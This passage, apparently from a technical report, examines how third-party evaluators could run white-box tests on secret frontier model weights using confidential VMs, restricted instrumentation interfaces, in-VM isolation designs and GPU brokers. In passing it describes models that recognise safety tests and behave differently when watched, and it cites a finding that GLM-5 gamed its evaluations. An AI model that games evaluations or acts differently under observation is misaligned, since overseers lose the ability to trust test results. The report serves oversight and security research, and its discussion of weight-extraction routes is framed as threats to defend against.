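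*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture to close that gap. The architecture is meant to find problems that black-box testing can't reliably detect, such as capabilities a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed.

The design uses confidential computing as its foundation and adds an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of instruments that give researchers analytical signals without revealing raw weights. This standard would let an evaluator send the same request to several developers, even though each has its own internal code. Results leave through a governed egress pipeline that limits how much a researcher could extract. OpenMined's allow-list has no equivalent of this pipeline.

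The paper also describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will find one acceptable. For example, the choice of host affects whom each side must trust. If the owner hosts the machine, it keeps physical control of the weights, but the evaluator depends entirely on attestation to keep the test questions secret. If the evaluator or a regulator hosts it, the owner has to send encrypted weights to a site where someone else could tamper with the hardware, and NVIDIA's guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks. A neutral host keeps physical control away from both sides, but both have to trust a third organisation with the hardware.

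The paper calls the confidential-computing layer production-ready, but the layer of evaluation instruments is still a design that needs to be built and tested. The paper recommends starting with a pilot facility of limited scope.

### Four operations and what they return

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank where Tlaie works on these evaluations, describes a similar architecture in a white paper. The architecture gives researchers four operations: activation capture, steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*). Pour Demain used GLM-5.1, an openly licensed language model, in a demonstration. Vultr's *GLM 5.1* page lists 744 billion parameters and 78 layers for the model.

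Activation capture records activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads and updates this list, which is called the residual stream. In GLM-5.1, the list has 6,144 numbers. Researchers often use captured activations to train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern, such as a sign that the model is lying.

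Steering changes the activations while the model is running. The researcher supplies a vector v, here a list of 6,144 numbers, and the interface adds it to the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and the operation returns the model's altered answer. Researchers often find v by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, including steering, to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. An evaluator could find the direction that represents "this is a test", subtract it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

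Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. GLM-5.1 has 256 experts and selects eight for each token. The operation returns the list of selected experts. A researcher might look for experts that the model uses mainly for questions about weapons.

Input gradients show which parts of a prompt matter most. The researcher chooses a score s, such as the probability that the model refuses to answer, and the interface calculates ∂s/∂x for every number x that represents the prompt. A large value means that a small change to x would change the score a lot. Gradients can also guide a search for prompts that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues report that they make such searches much more powerful for image models. Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word can't change by a tiny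 amount.

The operations release very different amounts of data. The sizes below assume two bytes for each activation or gradient and one byte for each expert's number.

| Operation | What the researcher sends | What comes back | Size per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Prompt and layer numbers | 6,144 numbers per layer | 12.3 kB per layer, or 958 kB for all 78 |
| Steering | Prompt, vector, layer and strength | The altered answer | A few bytes of text |
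| Expert-routing analysis | Prompt and layer numbers | Eight expert numbers per layer | 8 bytes per layer |
| Input gradients | Prompt and a score to explain | 6,144 numbers | 12.3 kB |

A researcher who captured activations from all 78 layers of GLM-5.1 for about 776,000 tokens would receive 744 GB, as much data as the model's weights at one byte each. Although activations are not weights, an owner would have good reason to limit how much data researchers can receive as well as which operations they can run.

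### The GLM-5.1 demonstration

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs with confidential computing switched on. It used vLLM, an open-source inference server, and vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the confidential containers, so theirs is a vendor's account. They report that the tools worked but ran about a third slower in confidential mode. They also report that Pour Demain demonstrated the access controls and governance layer from its white paper.

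The demonstration largely answers Tlaie and Farrell's doubt about scale. Studying large models is important because some behaviour doesn't appear in small ones. *vLLM-Lens*, the tool's announcement, cites research that found GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, gaming its evaluations but did not find smaller models doing so.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence that an interface can protect secret weights. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so its weights weren't secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma report running times but give no figures for how well the interface resisted attempts to extract the weights.

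vllm-lens also does not provide all four operations on its own. According to its announcement, it works only with the residual stream, which covers activation capture and steering. Expert-routing analysis and input gradients need additional code. Gradients are especially awkward to add to an inference server because they require a second calculation that works backwards through the layers, and the server normally runs the model only forwards, from prompt to answer.

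### Who writes the hooks

vllm-lens takes its measurements with hooks, small Python functions that run as the model reaches each layer. They run inside the inference workers, so a hook can copy the weights just as a plugin can. The arrangement counts as a restricted interface only if the researcher can't supply the Python.

The current version of vllm-lens meets that condition. Its documentation, PyPI's *vLLM-lens*, describes requests that contain settings and numbers. One field lists the layers to capture, and another holds steering vectors along with their layers, positions and strength. The tool then applies its own hooks. To add a different kind of hook, someone has to edit the source code. The documentation presents this as a tradeoff for high speed, but it also helps with security, because the owner can review the hooks once and include them in the measured guest image.

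The institute designed the tool for research, though, and an owner would have to restrict it further before letting outside researchers use it. In one example in the documentation, the request includes the file path of a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. If a protected service kept this field, a researcher could choose which files a process with access to the weights would try to open. The owner should let researchers choose from a list of approved adapters instead of supplying a path.

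The format of the request also matters, because Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code when a program loads the file. Even a steering vector could carry an attack if it arrived as a pickle file. NVIDIA's data-generation tool, Data Designer, has a similar risk because it can run templates written by users. NVIDIA's *Security* page warns that in a shared service, these templates are a possible route to remote code execution. The tool's secure mode converts the data a template can use into plain JSON-compatible values, because richer Python objects offer more ways to escape the sandbox.

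### Sending an experiment to a shared model

NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) give researchers far more freedom than vllm-lens. NNsight is a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF is a free service that runs those experiments on large shared models. NDIF advertises that users can examine and modify every step of a model's computation.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design and contrasts it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Garçon users can't safely share a model, so each needs a separate copy, which is expensive. NDIF instead received an "intervention graph", a description of the experiment as a set of connected steps.

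In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". NNsight converts the researcher's steps to JSON, a plain text format, and sends them to NDIF. A router passes the request to the machines running the model, each of which receives all the steps but holds only a slice of the weights. The machines carry out these steps between the model's own and store the values the researcher asked to save, ready for download.

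A graph is safer than a Python hook in one important way, which is that the server can refuse any step that isn't on its list, and the list can leave out opening files and network connections. This would do a lot to protect a decrypted weight file or the key. It would do much less to protect the weights in GPU memory, because NNsight supported all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, as well as training loops and changes to the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that users can't access the parameters directly and instead work with a copy. The copy prevents one researcher from damaging the model for everyone else, but it contains the same numbers, so it wouldn't stop a thief from reading them.

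On NDIF this does no harm, because the models it hosts have open weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies with secret models could adopt the system too. Such a company might also have to hide the model's structure, which NNsight users download to write their experiments. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive, and a researcher could learn from a single captured activation that GLM-5.1's residual stream has 6,144 numbers. Trask and colleagues plan to mask the architecture in the next milestone of their own project, using frameworks that, like NNsight, let a researcher write an experiment first and run it later.

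NNsight now compiles the researcher's code and runs it directly as PyTorch in a separate thread, which waits at each layer for the model to supply the values, according to an NNsight guide. Experiments are easier to write because normal Python conditions and loops work. But such code could reach the weights, as a plugin could, unless something else restricted it. NDIF checks the sender's API key before queuing a job, which identifies the sender but doesn't show what the code will do. A service running such code on a secret model would need a strong sandbox, because the safety of the weights would depend on it.

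The guide also explains that anything the code prints goes back to the researcher as a log message. A limit on saved results would therefore be useless unless it covered logs too.

### One request from submission to result

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a secret model with GLM-5.1's dimensions can recognise safety tests. The auditor has 200 prompts of 500 tokens each, and a probe consisting of a list of 6,144 numbers, w, and a constant, b. For each prompt, the probe calculates

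score = w · h + b,

where h is the residual stream at layer 40 for the last token. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. A high score suggests that the model thinks it is being tested. A careful service could handle the request in six steps, each with its own check:

1. The owner and auditor agree on the permitted operations and an export limit. The key service checks the machine's attestation before it releases the key, and the auditor checks it before sending any prompts.
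2. The auditor signs the request and encrypts it so that only the VM can read it. The interface verifies the signature and confirms that this auditor may use probes.
3. The interface reads the request as plain data. It checks that layer 40 exists and that w contains exactly 6,144 finite numbers, and it rejects the request if there is an unexpected field, such as a file path.
4. Before running the model, the interface works out how much data would leave. At two bytes each, 200 scores take 400 bytes. The activations for every token at that layer would take 1.23 GB, so a request for those could fail here.
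5. The owner's hook captures h, and trusted code calculates the scores and deletes the activations. If the server is handling other requests at the same time, the code must also check that each activation belongs to this auditor.
6. A separate egress program checks that the result consists of 200 numbers in the agreed format, subtracts 400 bytes from the auditor's allowance, and records the release. It replaces any detailed error message with a short standard code, then encrypts the result for the auditor.

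This works smoothly because the auditor already has a probe. Training one requires activations from prompts with known answers. Exporting these for 1,000 prompts, at one layer and for the last token only, would mean sending out 12.3 MB, about 30,000 times the size of the final scores. The interface could avoid the export by offering an operation that trains the probe inside the VM and returns only w and b. Someone would have to write that operation, and both sides would have to accept it.

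### How much the interface should allow

Researchers can measure only what the designers included, and new methods often need something else. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) describes another vLLM plugin and gives the example of using a model's attention to detect prompt injection (hidden instructions in a text that hijack the model). Attention values determine how much each token draws on the others, and an interface that handled only the residual stream couldn't provide them. Adding them would mean writing and reviewing a new operation, rebuilding the guest image and approving the image's new measurements.

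The four Pour Demain operations also leave out fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues include in de facto white-box access. This is a serious omission for an architecture meant to find suppressed capabilities and hazardous knowledge. Developers train models not to use dangerous abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored those abilities. An interface could offer fine-tuning without releasing the weights, as OpenAI already did for GPT-3.5 customers.

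Some methods, such as training a sparse autoencoder, need more data than a strict export limit would allow. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features people can interpret. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting activations from one layer of the model Kimi K2 Thinking for three billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression. That is roughly 44 times the size of GLM-5.1's weights at one byte per weight. The training would have to happen inside the protected system, using code the owner had approved.

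Researchers will therefore keep asking for a richer interface, and a rich enough interface is a programming language. The vllm-lens developers are already working on a Garçon-style interface, and *vLLM Hook v0* describes monitoring as "passive programming" and steering as "active programming". If researchers can combine operations freely, the interface has the same weakness as OpenMined's allow-list.

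The logit lens, a standard technique in NNsight's guide, shows how hard it can be to separate research from theft. The researcher takes activations from the middle of the model and feeds them to its final layer to see which word the model would predict at that point. If the researcher instead feeds that layer a list of zeros with a single 1, the output is one column of the layer's weights. To prevent this, the owner could provide the logit lens as a fixed operation that accepts only the model's own activations. Even then, a very strong steering vector could outweigh those activations and give the researcher control of the input, so the owner would also have to limit steering strength or return only the top few words.

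The most workable compromise is probably a small set of fixed operations for routine use, with code review for anything new. This would require much less review than OpenMined's approach, since hundreds of experiments could use one approved operation. But the owner would still decide which operations to add, and might reject the one most likely to expose a fault. Casper and colleagues' proposal for adjudicating disputes would help if the adjudicator could overrule the owner.

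### The interface's own code

Every operation adds code to the trusted computing base. According to the vllm-lens announcement, vLLM's plugin system is poorly documented and AI coding agents struggle to understand the server's internals. vLLM saves time by processing tokens from many requests together, so vllm-lens has to track which activations belong to which request. A tracking error could send one evaluator's data to another, or steer the wrong conversation and spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. Giving each evaluator a separate VM would prevent such mix-ups but lose the savings from sharing a model.

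A commercial developer might not use vLLM. The instruments would then have to connect to the developer's secret serving code, a step that caused trouble even in the simpler Gemini pilots. A standard interface could make the requests look the same for every developer, but each developer would still need different code to carry them out.

The evaluator has to trust this code as well. A dishonest owner could make it return activations from the wrong layer or remove an incriminating pattern, and the results would still look plausible. As a partial check, the evaluator could run an open model through the same interface and compare the results with those from a copy on their own computer. Attestation could then confirm that the same software was running with the secret model. However, the evaluator would have to read the code to rule out that it treats the two models differently.

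## Confining untrusted code inside the confidential VM

Researchers who need more than a fixed menu of operations have to run their own code. Many computer scientists who work on operating systems think arbitrary code can share a confidential VM with a secret if a component smaller and more trustworthy than the guest kernel confines the code. The weight owner would examine that component once instead of reading every program, and researchers could change an experiment ten times a day without showing it to anyone.

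In-VM isolation is any barrier between programs inside one confidential VM. Ordinary Linux offers several such barriers, but they all depend on the guest kernel.

### Barriers that depend on the guest kernel

The Linux kernel keeps user accounts and containers apart by checking what each program may open, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can bypass both kinds of separation. Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, such as opening a file. Linux has several hundred of these calls, and a system-call filter makes a takeover harder by rejecting any that aren't on an approved list. But the kernel itself enforces the list and carries out the permitted calls, so a bug in one of them can still give an attacker control of the whole VM.

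gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel in the way. It is an ordinary program that imitates Linux, answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and the real kernel afterwards. GPU programs benefit less, because gVisor can't imitate NVIDIA's driver and has to forward the calls meant for it to the real one.

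The guest kernel is a poor basis for isolating the weights from researchers' code. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) puts Linux at more than 31 million lines of code, with hundreds of new vulnerabilities discovered each year. A single server runs only part of that code, but even that part is far too large for a weight owner to check.

### A privilege level above the kernel

Processors have privilege levels, called rings, that separate the kernel from ordinary programs. AMD's SEV-SNP adds four virtual machine privilege levels inside each confidential VM, from VMPL0, the most powerful, to VMPL3. Software at one level can set whether lower levels may read, write to or run code from each page of memory. The processor enforces these permissions even against a kernel, so a kernel at VMPL3 can manage its own programs but can't read a page if VMPL0 has denied it read access.

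This allows a small program, the monitor, to block the guest kernel from accessing some memory. In Veil, the monitor is part of the boot image, so attestation covers it. The processor starts the monitor first, at VMPL0. The monitor removes less privileged levels' access to its own pages, then starts Linux at VMPL3. Linux can't restore that access because software can only change permissions for levels less privileged than its own. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having the kernel try to overwrite the monitor's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory addresses, and the VM halted as intended.

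Engineers already use the top privilege level, VMPL0, for other trusted services. *Trusted in-guest services with the secure VM service module* (Rödel, 2023) describes software at VMPL0 that can provide a virtual TPM security chip while the operating system runs at a less privileged level.

Intel's partitioning feature achieves a similar separation by nesting VMs inside a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain. A hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) inside the trust domain runs up to three further VMs and controls which parts of the domain's memory each one can access. Ge, Kuo and Cui (2022) had proposed a similar layout in Hecate, a system that runs an unmodified, ordinary VM inside a confidential one.

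Nested virtualization would suit an audit well. The researcher's code could run on its own Linux kernel, and the researcher could even have root access to that system. To reach the owner's part of the machine, an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break the inner hypervisor or find a flaw in the program that passes data between the two parts.

However, a customer who rents a confidential VM may not be able to install such a monitor. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that some cloud providers already run their own component, called a paravisor, at the top level. The customer would need the provider's help to add anything there, and the weight owner would also have to trust the paravisor.

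### Veil and Cabin

The research prototype Veil uses AMD's privilege levels to protect a program from the kernel, while another prototype, Cabin, uses them to protect the kernel from a program.

Ahmad and colleagues assume that an attacker will eventually take over the guest kernel through a bug. Their system, Veil, therefore runs a sensitive program at VMPL2, where the kernel, at VMPL3, cannot reach it. Veil's monitor gives the program its own protected page tables and measures its contents so that a remote user can check them.

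Veil assumes the shielded program is trustworthy and lets it send out any data through system calls. Shielding the researcher's code would therefore protect the researcher from a hostile kernel, but it would not stop the code from sending out any weights it could read. Shielding the owner's inference server would make more sense, because a researcher who took over the guest kernel still could not read the copy of the weights in main memory.

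Veil slowed five real programs, including a web server and two databases, by between 4.9% and 63.9%. The slowdown occurs mainly when a program exits its shielded environment. A virtual processor cannot change its privilege level, so Veil creates a copy of it for each level and has the host switch between them. One switch took 7,135 processor cycles, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary VM to hand control to its host. Common system calls took 3.3 to 7.1 times as long. The monitor and its services total about 4,100 lines of code, which an owner could realistically check. However, the prototype's shielded programs can use only one thread, and a real inference server needs many.

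*Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) introduces Cabin, which runs the untrusted program at a lower privilege level than the guest kernel. If the program breaks out of its normal restrictions, the hardware still limits which memory it can reach. The program's system calls pass through a filter to the guest kernel, which is trusted in Cabin's design. The prototype is limited to one thread. It added about 5% to the running time of Nbench, a set of processor tests, and about 10% to that of WolfSSL, a cryptography library. System calls measured on their own were several times slower.

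Cabin is closer to what the weight owner needs because it confines the researcher's program. The owner still has to rely on the guest kernel to handle the permitted calls correctly, which is also the weakness of an ordinary filter, though the attacker has fewer options.

### Letting code use a secret without passing it on

Some programs must read the secret to do their job. Ryoan, a system that Hunt, Zhu and colleagues published in 2016, addressed this case. For example, a user might want a company's program to analyse medical records without letting the company keep them. The user can't inspect the program, so Ryoan lets it read the records but blocks every route by which it could send them elsewhere.

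Ryoan used Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single process instead of a whole VM. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), Ryoan ran each program in a modified version of Native Client, a Google sandbox that restricts the machine instructions a program may contain. The user's data could flow only along an agreed chain of programs. Ryoan reset every sandbox after each request so a program couldn't store one user's secret and release it while serving the next user.

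Erebor applies the same idea to confidential VMs. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls both the service program and the guest kernel, which may work together. The design has to stop the kernel from reading a client's data and the program from leaking it.

The monitor does not use a separate privilege level, so it needs no changes to the cloud provider's software. It starts first, scans the guest kernel before loading it, and rejects any kernel that contains certain sensitive instructions, such as those that change the page tables' location. The kernel has to call the monitor to carry out these operations, and the monitor can reject the call. Intel's protection keys, which attach access rights to pages of memory, prevent the kernel from altering the monitor or the page tables directly.

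The service program runs in a sandbox with a library that provides files, memory and threads without calling the kernel. The program can load whatever it needs before the client's data arrives. Once the data arrives, the monitor kills the program if it makes any system call except a special one for exchanging data with the client. The monitor encrypts the result for the client and pads it to a fixed length so its size reveals nothing. When the session ends, the monitor fills the sandbox's memory with zeros.

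Erebor added between 4.5% and 13.2% to the running time of five services on an Intel server, with the largest slowdown for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on processor cores. Its monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. Zhang and colleagues do not address leaks through timing and shared processor caches. They say a complete and efficient defence against these would need hardware changes.

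The four designs protect different things:

| Design | What it protects | From whom | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoan | A user's data | The program processing it, and the host's operating system | Intel SGX |
| Veil | A program and its data | The guest kernel | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cabin | The guest kernel and the rest of the VM | The confined program | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Erebor | A client's data | The program processing it, and the guest kernel | Intel TDX |

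Ryoan and Erebor both confine a distrusted program that processes secret data, as an audit requires, but they return the result to whoever supplied the data. In Erebor, the client sends in the data and receives the answer, and the company that wrote the program gets nothing. In an audit, the weights are the secret data, and the researcher who wrote the program needs the result. The sandbox would still block every other way for data to leave, but the result itself would carry information from the weights to the researcher, whom the owner distrusts.

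*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes a "Commitment Manifest" that lists the datasets and programs that several parties who don't trust each other bring to one confidential VM, and states which party may access each input and output. The manifest becomes part of the VM's attested state, so every party can check it. A weight owner and a researcher could use one to agree that only the researcher receives the scores. This would settle who gets the result, but the owner would need another rule about what it may contain.

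### Why the GPU needs a barrier of its own

All the measurements so far are for programs on the CPU, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude accelerators such as GPUs. Erebor's prototype also turns off loadable kernel modules, the form in which NVIDIA supplies its Linux driver. Erebor's rule against system calls would also cause problems, because GPU programs depend on the driver for tasks such as reserving memory.

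The privilege levels control access to the VM's main memory, but not which GPU program can read which part of the GPU's memory. A GPU program is a function that thousands of threads run at once. Each thread can calculate the memory addresses it uses, and the GPU's own page tables determine whether those addresses are valid in the current context. If a researcher's GPU program runs in the inference server's context, the weights are at valid addresses, so the program could start from the activations it was meant to analyse and read onwards until it found the weights.

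A separate GPU context stops the researcher's program from reading the weights, but also from reading the activations, so a trusted program has to copy the activations across. The contexts could share the GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use one GPU at the same time. Wang and Oswald consider the service unsuitable for customers who distrust each other, because it lacks the isolation of true GPU virtualisation (*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, 2024). On newer NVIDIA GPUs, each program using the service has its own address space, but a serious error in one can still stop the others. Wang and Oswald also warn that GPUs have historically been poor at clearing old data from memory. Whoever manages the GPU should therefore erase each block of memory before giving the researcher's program access to it.

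Confidential mode may create a further problem, because ordinary programs on an H100 share each copy engine's encryption keys. If a researcher's program could read one of these keys and send it to the operator, and the operator had recorded the encrypted traffic, the operator might be able to decrypt data the inference server had sent to the GPU, possibly including the weights.

Gu and colleagues list several known attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including leaks through shared caches and ways of injecting code. They note that these attacks typically require the attacker and victim to share an execution domain with direct access to the GPU. This requirement offers some protection against an outside host, but a researcher whose program has its own GPU context inside the VM already meets it.

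### A broker that alone holds the GPU

These problems are easier to manage if the researcher's program has no direct access to the GPU. Instead, the program can send requests to a broker, a trusted process that has sole access to the GPU and carries out requests from other programs. Unlike a restricted interface, a broker also lets researchers send new GPU programs to run.

*Guardian* (2024) describes such a broker for sharing a GPU among several customers. It intercepts every CUDA call and forwards it to a process called grdManager. The customers' programs have no GPU context of their own, so they can't bypass the broker. Each customer gets a partition of the GPU's memory, and all the customers' GPU programs run in the same address space.

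To keep each program in its own partition, Guardian rewrites it before running it. The broker supplies two extra values at each launch, the start and end of the customer's partition. Before every instruction that reads or writes memory, Guardian inserts a check that the address a satisfies

start ≤ a < end.

Guardian also inserts checks before indirect branches, which jump to an address the program has calculated, because a program could otherwise use them to skip the memory checks. Its memory checks enforce only the limits of the whole partition. Tracking every array separately would take much more memory and time, and it wouldn't make the weights any safer if they were in another partition.

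Guardian makes these changes in PTX, an intermediate language for NVIDIA GPUs. This makes it the most directly relevant of the GPU designs, although it was built to share ordinary GPUs, not to protect weights inside a confidential VM. NVIDIA's closed-source compiler then turns the modified PTX into machine code, so the weight owner must trust it to preserve the checks. The broker must also refuse GPU programs that arrive as machine code, because Guardian can add checks only to PTX.

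### Checking GPU programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does most of its checking when a GPU program loads. Its validator reads the program's machine code and tries to prove that the program can access only permitted regions of memory. Because the validator examines the compiler's final output, users don't have to trust the compiler.

For example, suppose a GPU program fills an array using 128 blocks of 256 threads, or 32,768 threads in all. Thread i writes four bytes at

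address = base + 4i,

where i runs from 0 to 32,767. The last thread writes at base + 131,068, so the program touches exactly 131,072 bytes. The validator can prove that every write stays inside the permitted region if base is in that region and at least 131,072 bytes from its end. It doesn't know base in advance, so it records this as a precondition. A monitor then checks the precondition each time the program runs.

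The method works well for neural networks because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the programs that do this read memory in regular patterns. It can't follow an access such as a[b[i]], where the program reads a number from memory and uses it as a position in another array. The programmer has to add a check similar to Guardian's for each such access.

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD Radeon RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card. The results ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower, with the speedups coming from a simpler driver. BERT, a small language model, ran 2% slower, and training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took no longer than usual. Validating all the GPU programs for the GPT-2 training took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when they loaded.

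Honeycomb also removes the ordinary GPU driver from the trusted computing base by checking the driver's instructions to the GPU. The AMD driver for this one card has about 608,000 lines of code, and Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in it. Honeycomb's trusted code is about 83,000 lines, around one-eighteenth the size of the Linux kernel and driver code it replaces but 20 times the size of Veil's monitor.

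Honeycomb can also pass data quickly between programs that are isolated from each other. A trusted function copies the data within the GPU to a buffer that the receiving program can read but not change. An inference server could give activations to a researcher's program this way without exposing the weights. Honeycomb reached about 233 GB per second, compared with 0.41 GB per second through an encrypted buffer in main memory. At those rates, transferring the activations for 100,000 tokens at one layer of GLM-5.1 (1.23 GB) would take about 5 milliseconds instead of 3 seconds.

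This prototype differs from an audit on NVIDIA hardware in several ways. Honeycomb puts each application in its own confidential VM and the GPU driver in another, so it does not demonstrate sharing one VM between programs that must be protected from each other. Mai and colleagues had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the driver's VM when they ran their tests. The prototype's graphics card has no equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode. A version for NVIDIA GPUs would need a validator for NVIDIA's machine code, which the company doesn't fully document.

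Preparing software for the validator takes work, too. The GPT-2 training needed 44 added checks and 1,529 preconditions, though a script could write many of the preconditions. Changing PyTorch to load the validated programs was harder than writing the preconditions. A researcher who writes a new GPU program would have to satisfy the validator before getting any results, which might mean rewriting safe code that is too irregular for the validator to analyze.

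Some requests to the broker remain unsafe even with Guardian or Honeycomb. For example, if the broker offers an unrestricted logit lens, a researcher can use it to extract the final layer's weights even if every GPU program stays within its partition.

### From upload to result

These parts could fit together on an AMD server with an NVIDIA GPU. The monitor would run at VMPL0. The owner's partition, at VMPL1, would contain a trimmed Linux kernel, the NVIDIA driver, the inference server and the broker. The researcher's partition, at VMPL2, would be a nested VM with its own Linux kernel but no network and no direct access to the GPU.

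The monitor starts first and blocks the researcher's partition from accessing the owner's memory. The owner's software then requests the decryption key. AMD's attestation report includes the privilege level of the software that requested the report, as Ahmad and colleagues explain, so the key service can refuse any request from VMPL2. This prevents a researcher's program from obtaining the key by impersonating the inference server.

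The researcher encrypts a program and some test prompts so that only their own partition can read them. The program might search the activations for signs that the model recognises a safety test, using a new method that no fixed interface supports. It runs normally in the nested VM and can use any Python library. To use the model, it writes a request to a small area of memory that it shares with the broker.

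The broker treats that request as hostile input. It copies the request before reading it, so that the program can't change it during the check, and then checks the size of every field. It then asks the inference server to run the prompts and copies the chosen activations into the researcher's section of GPU memory. If the researcher has supplied a GPU program to analyse them, the broker validates it as Honeycomb does, adds checks to it as Guardian does, or does both. The GPU program can read the activations and write its results, but it can't read the weights.

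At the end of a job, the researcher's program writes its answer to an output buffer, which is the only way the monitor lets data out. A filter in the owner's partition checks the answer's size and format, encrypts it for the researcher and sends it. The broker erases the researcher's GPU memory, and the monitor resets the nested VM so that nothing the job stored carries over to the next one.

The researcher's code can be completely private in this arrangement, unless the agreed filter or validator needs to see part of it. But as with a restricted interface, the researcher has to trust the owner's code to return the right activations. If both sides checked and attested the monitor, it could keep the owner's kernel from reading any of the researcher's memory except the area they share.

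The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | What exists | What an audit on NVIDIA GPUs still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege levels, and attestation that reports them | Commercial AMD processors | The provider's help if its paravisor holds the top level |
| A nested VM for the researcher | Hecate, a research design, and paravisors in commercial clouds | A monitor that serves the owner and researcher equally |
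| A sandbox that blocks every other exit | Erebor, a prototype for Intel processors | A safe channel to the GPU broker |
| A broker that adds memory checks | Guardian, a prototype for ordinary GPU sharing | A demonstration in confidential mode |
| Validation of GPU machine code | Honeycomb, a prototype on an AMD graphics card | A validator for NVIDIA's machine code |
| Passing activations within GPU memory | Honeycomb, on the same card | A version for NVIDIA's confidential mode |

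Nobody appears to have shown the whole arrangement working, with or without NVIDIA's confidential mode. Honeycomb's tests used one GPU, but a large model would also require coordinating the arrangement across eight.

Recent research has focused more on controlling what untrusted software sends out than on dividing a GPU. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean et al., 2025) proposes a sandbox around the input and output of software used to train language models on confidential data. This software is large and changes rapidly, and the sandbox would let an organisation use it without trusting it to keep the data secret. Such a sandbox could be useful around an entire audit, but it would not by itself stop the researcher's GPU program from reading the weights.

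Some experiments need to read the weights directly. A researcher might want to look for patterns in them, or compare two versions of a model to find out what training changed. A broker that hides the weights would make this impossible. The owner could instead put the program and the weights in one sandbox, as Ryoan does with a user's data, and block every output except the result. A fault in the GPU's memory checks would then matter much less, because the program would already have permission to read the weights. The owner would rely on blocking the other outputs and strictly limiting what the result could contain.

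## Keeping outside code off the machine that holds the weights

Confining a researcher's program inside the weight owner's confidential VM would require extra software that nobody has finished building for GPUs. Processors already isolate confidential VMs from each other, so giving each party its own confidential VM is simpler.

The researcher's code can run in a second confidential VM that exchanges messages with the one holding the weights. A stricter approach keeps the weights in an isolated network that runs only software the owner has signed, and the researcher may have to work in a secure room on the owner's site.

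### Inference services that keep callers outside

Designs for commercial AI services already keep a secret model apart from the programs that use it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how a model owner, a customer and a cloud company can run a model together when each treats the others as possible attackers. The model runs in a hardware-protected environment whose only connection to the outside is a predefined tunnel to programs on the host. The encrypted weights, their key, the customer's prompts and the model's answers pass through this tunnel, and the customer's software stays outside. The program that holds the weights may use them only as inference requires, and all the parties can read its source code.

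NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture also separates outside code from the weights. The role closest to an outside researcher is the application developer, who writes the software that sends prompts to the model and handles its answers. NVIDIA does not trust this developer with the model's keys or its unencrypted weights. The developer can write any program, but the program has to call the model over an encrypted web connection. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules and the policy for releasing the key, rather than read all of each other's source code.

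Both designs are for ordinary use of a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave interpretability research out of scope, and NVIDIA's *Scope* leaves out training and fine-tuning. An auditor could use either design almost unchanged to send prompts and read answers, but would need the owner to add the operations of a restricted interface to get activations. Under NVIDIA's rules, any component that has access to activations must also be inside the attested boundary, so the researcher's code would need its own confidential VM.

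### How the two VMs check each other

In this section, the weight VM is the machine that holds the weights, and the research VM is the researcher's machine. The operator's host carries the traffic between them, so each must check that it is connected to the other and not to a program the operator has put in between. A genuine attestation report is not enough, because the operator could forward the real research VM's report while handling the connection itself.

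The solution is for each VM to put its own public key in its attestation report, as OpenMined's shared machine does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this for customers who send confidential prompts, and it works in both directions:

1. Each VM sends the other a nonce.
2. Each replies with an attestation report that includes the nonce and its public key. A VM with a GPU adds the GPU's evidence.
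3. Each checks the other's report against the measurements both sides agreed on and confirms that debugging is off.
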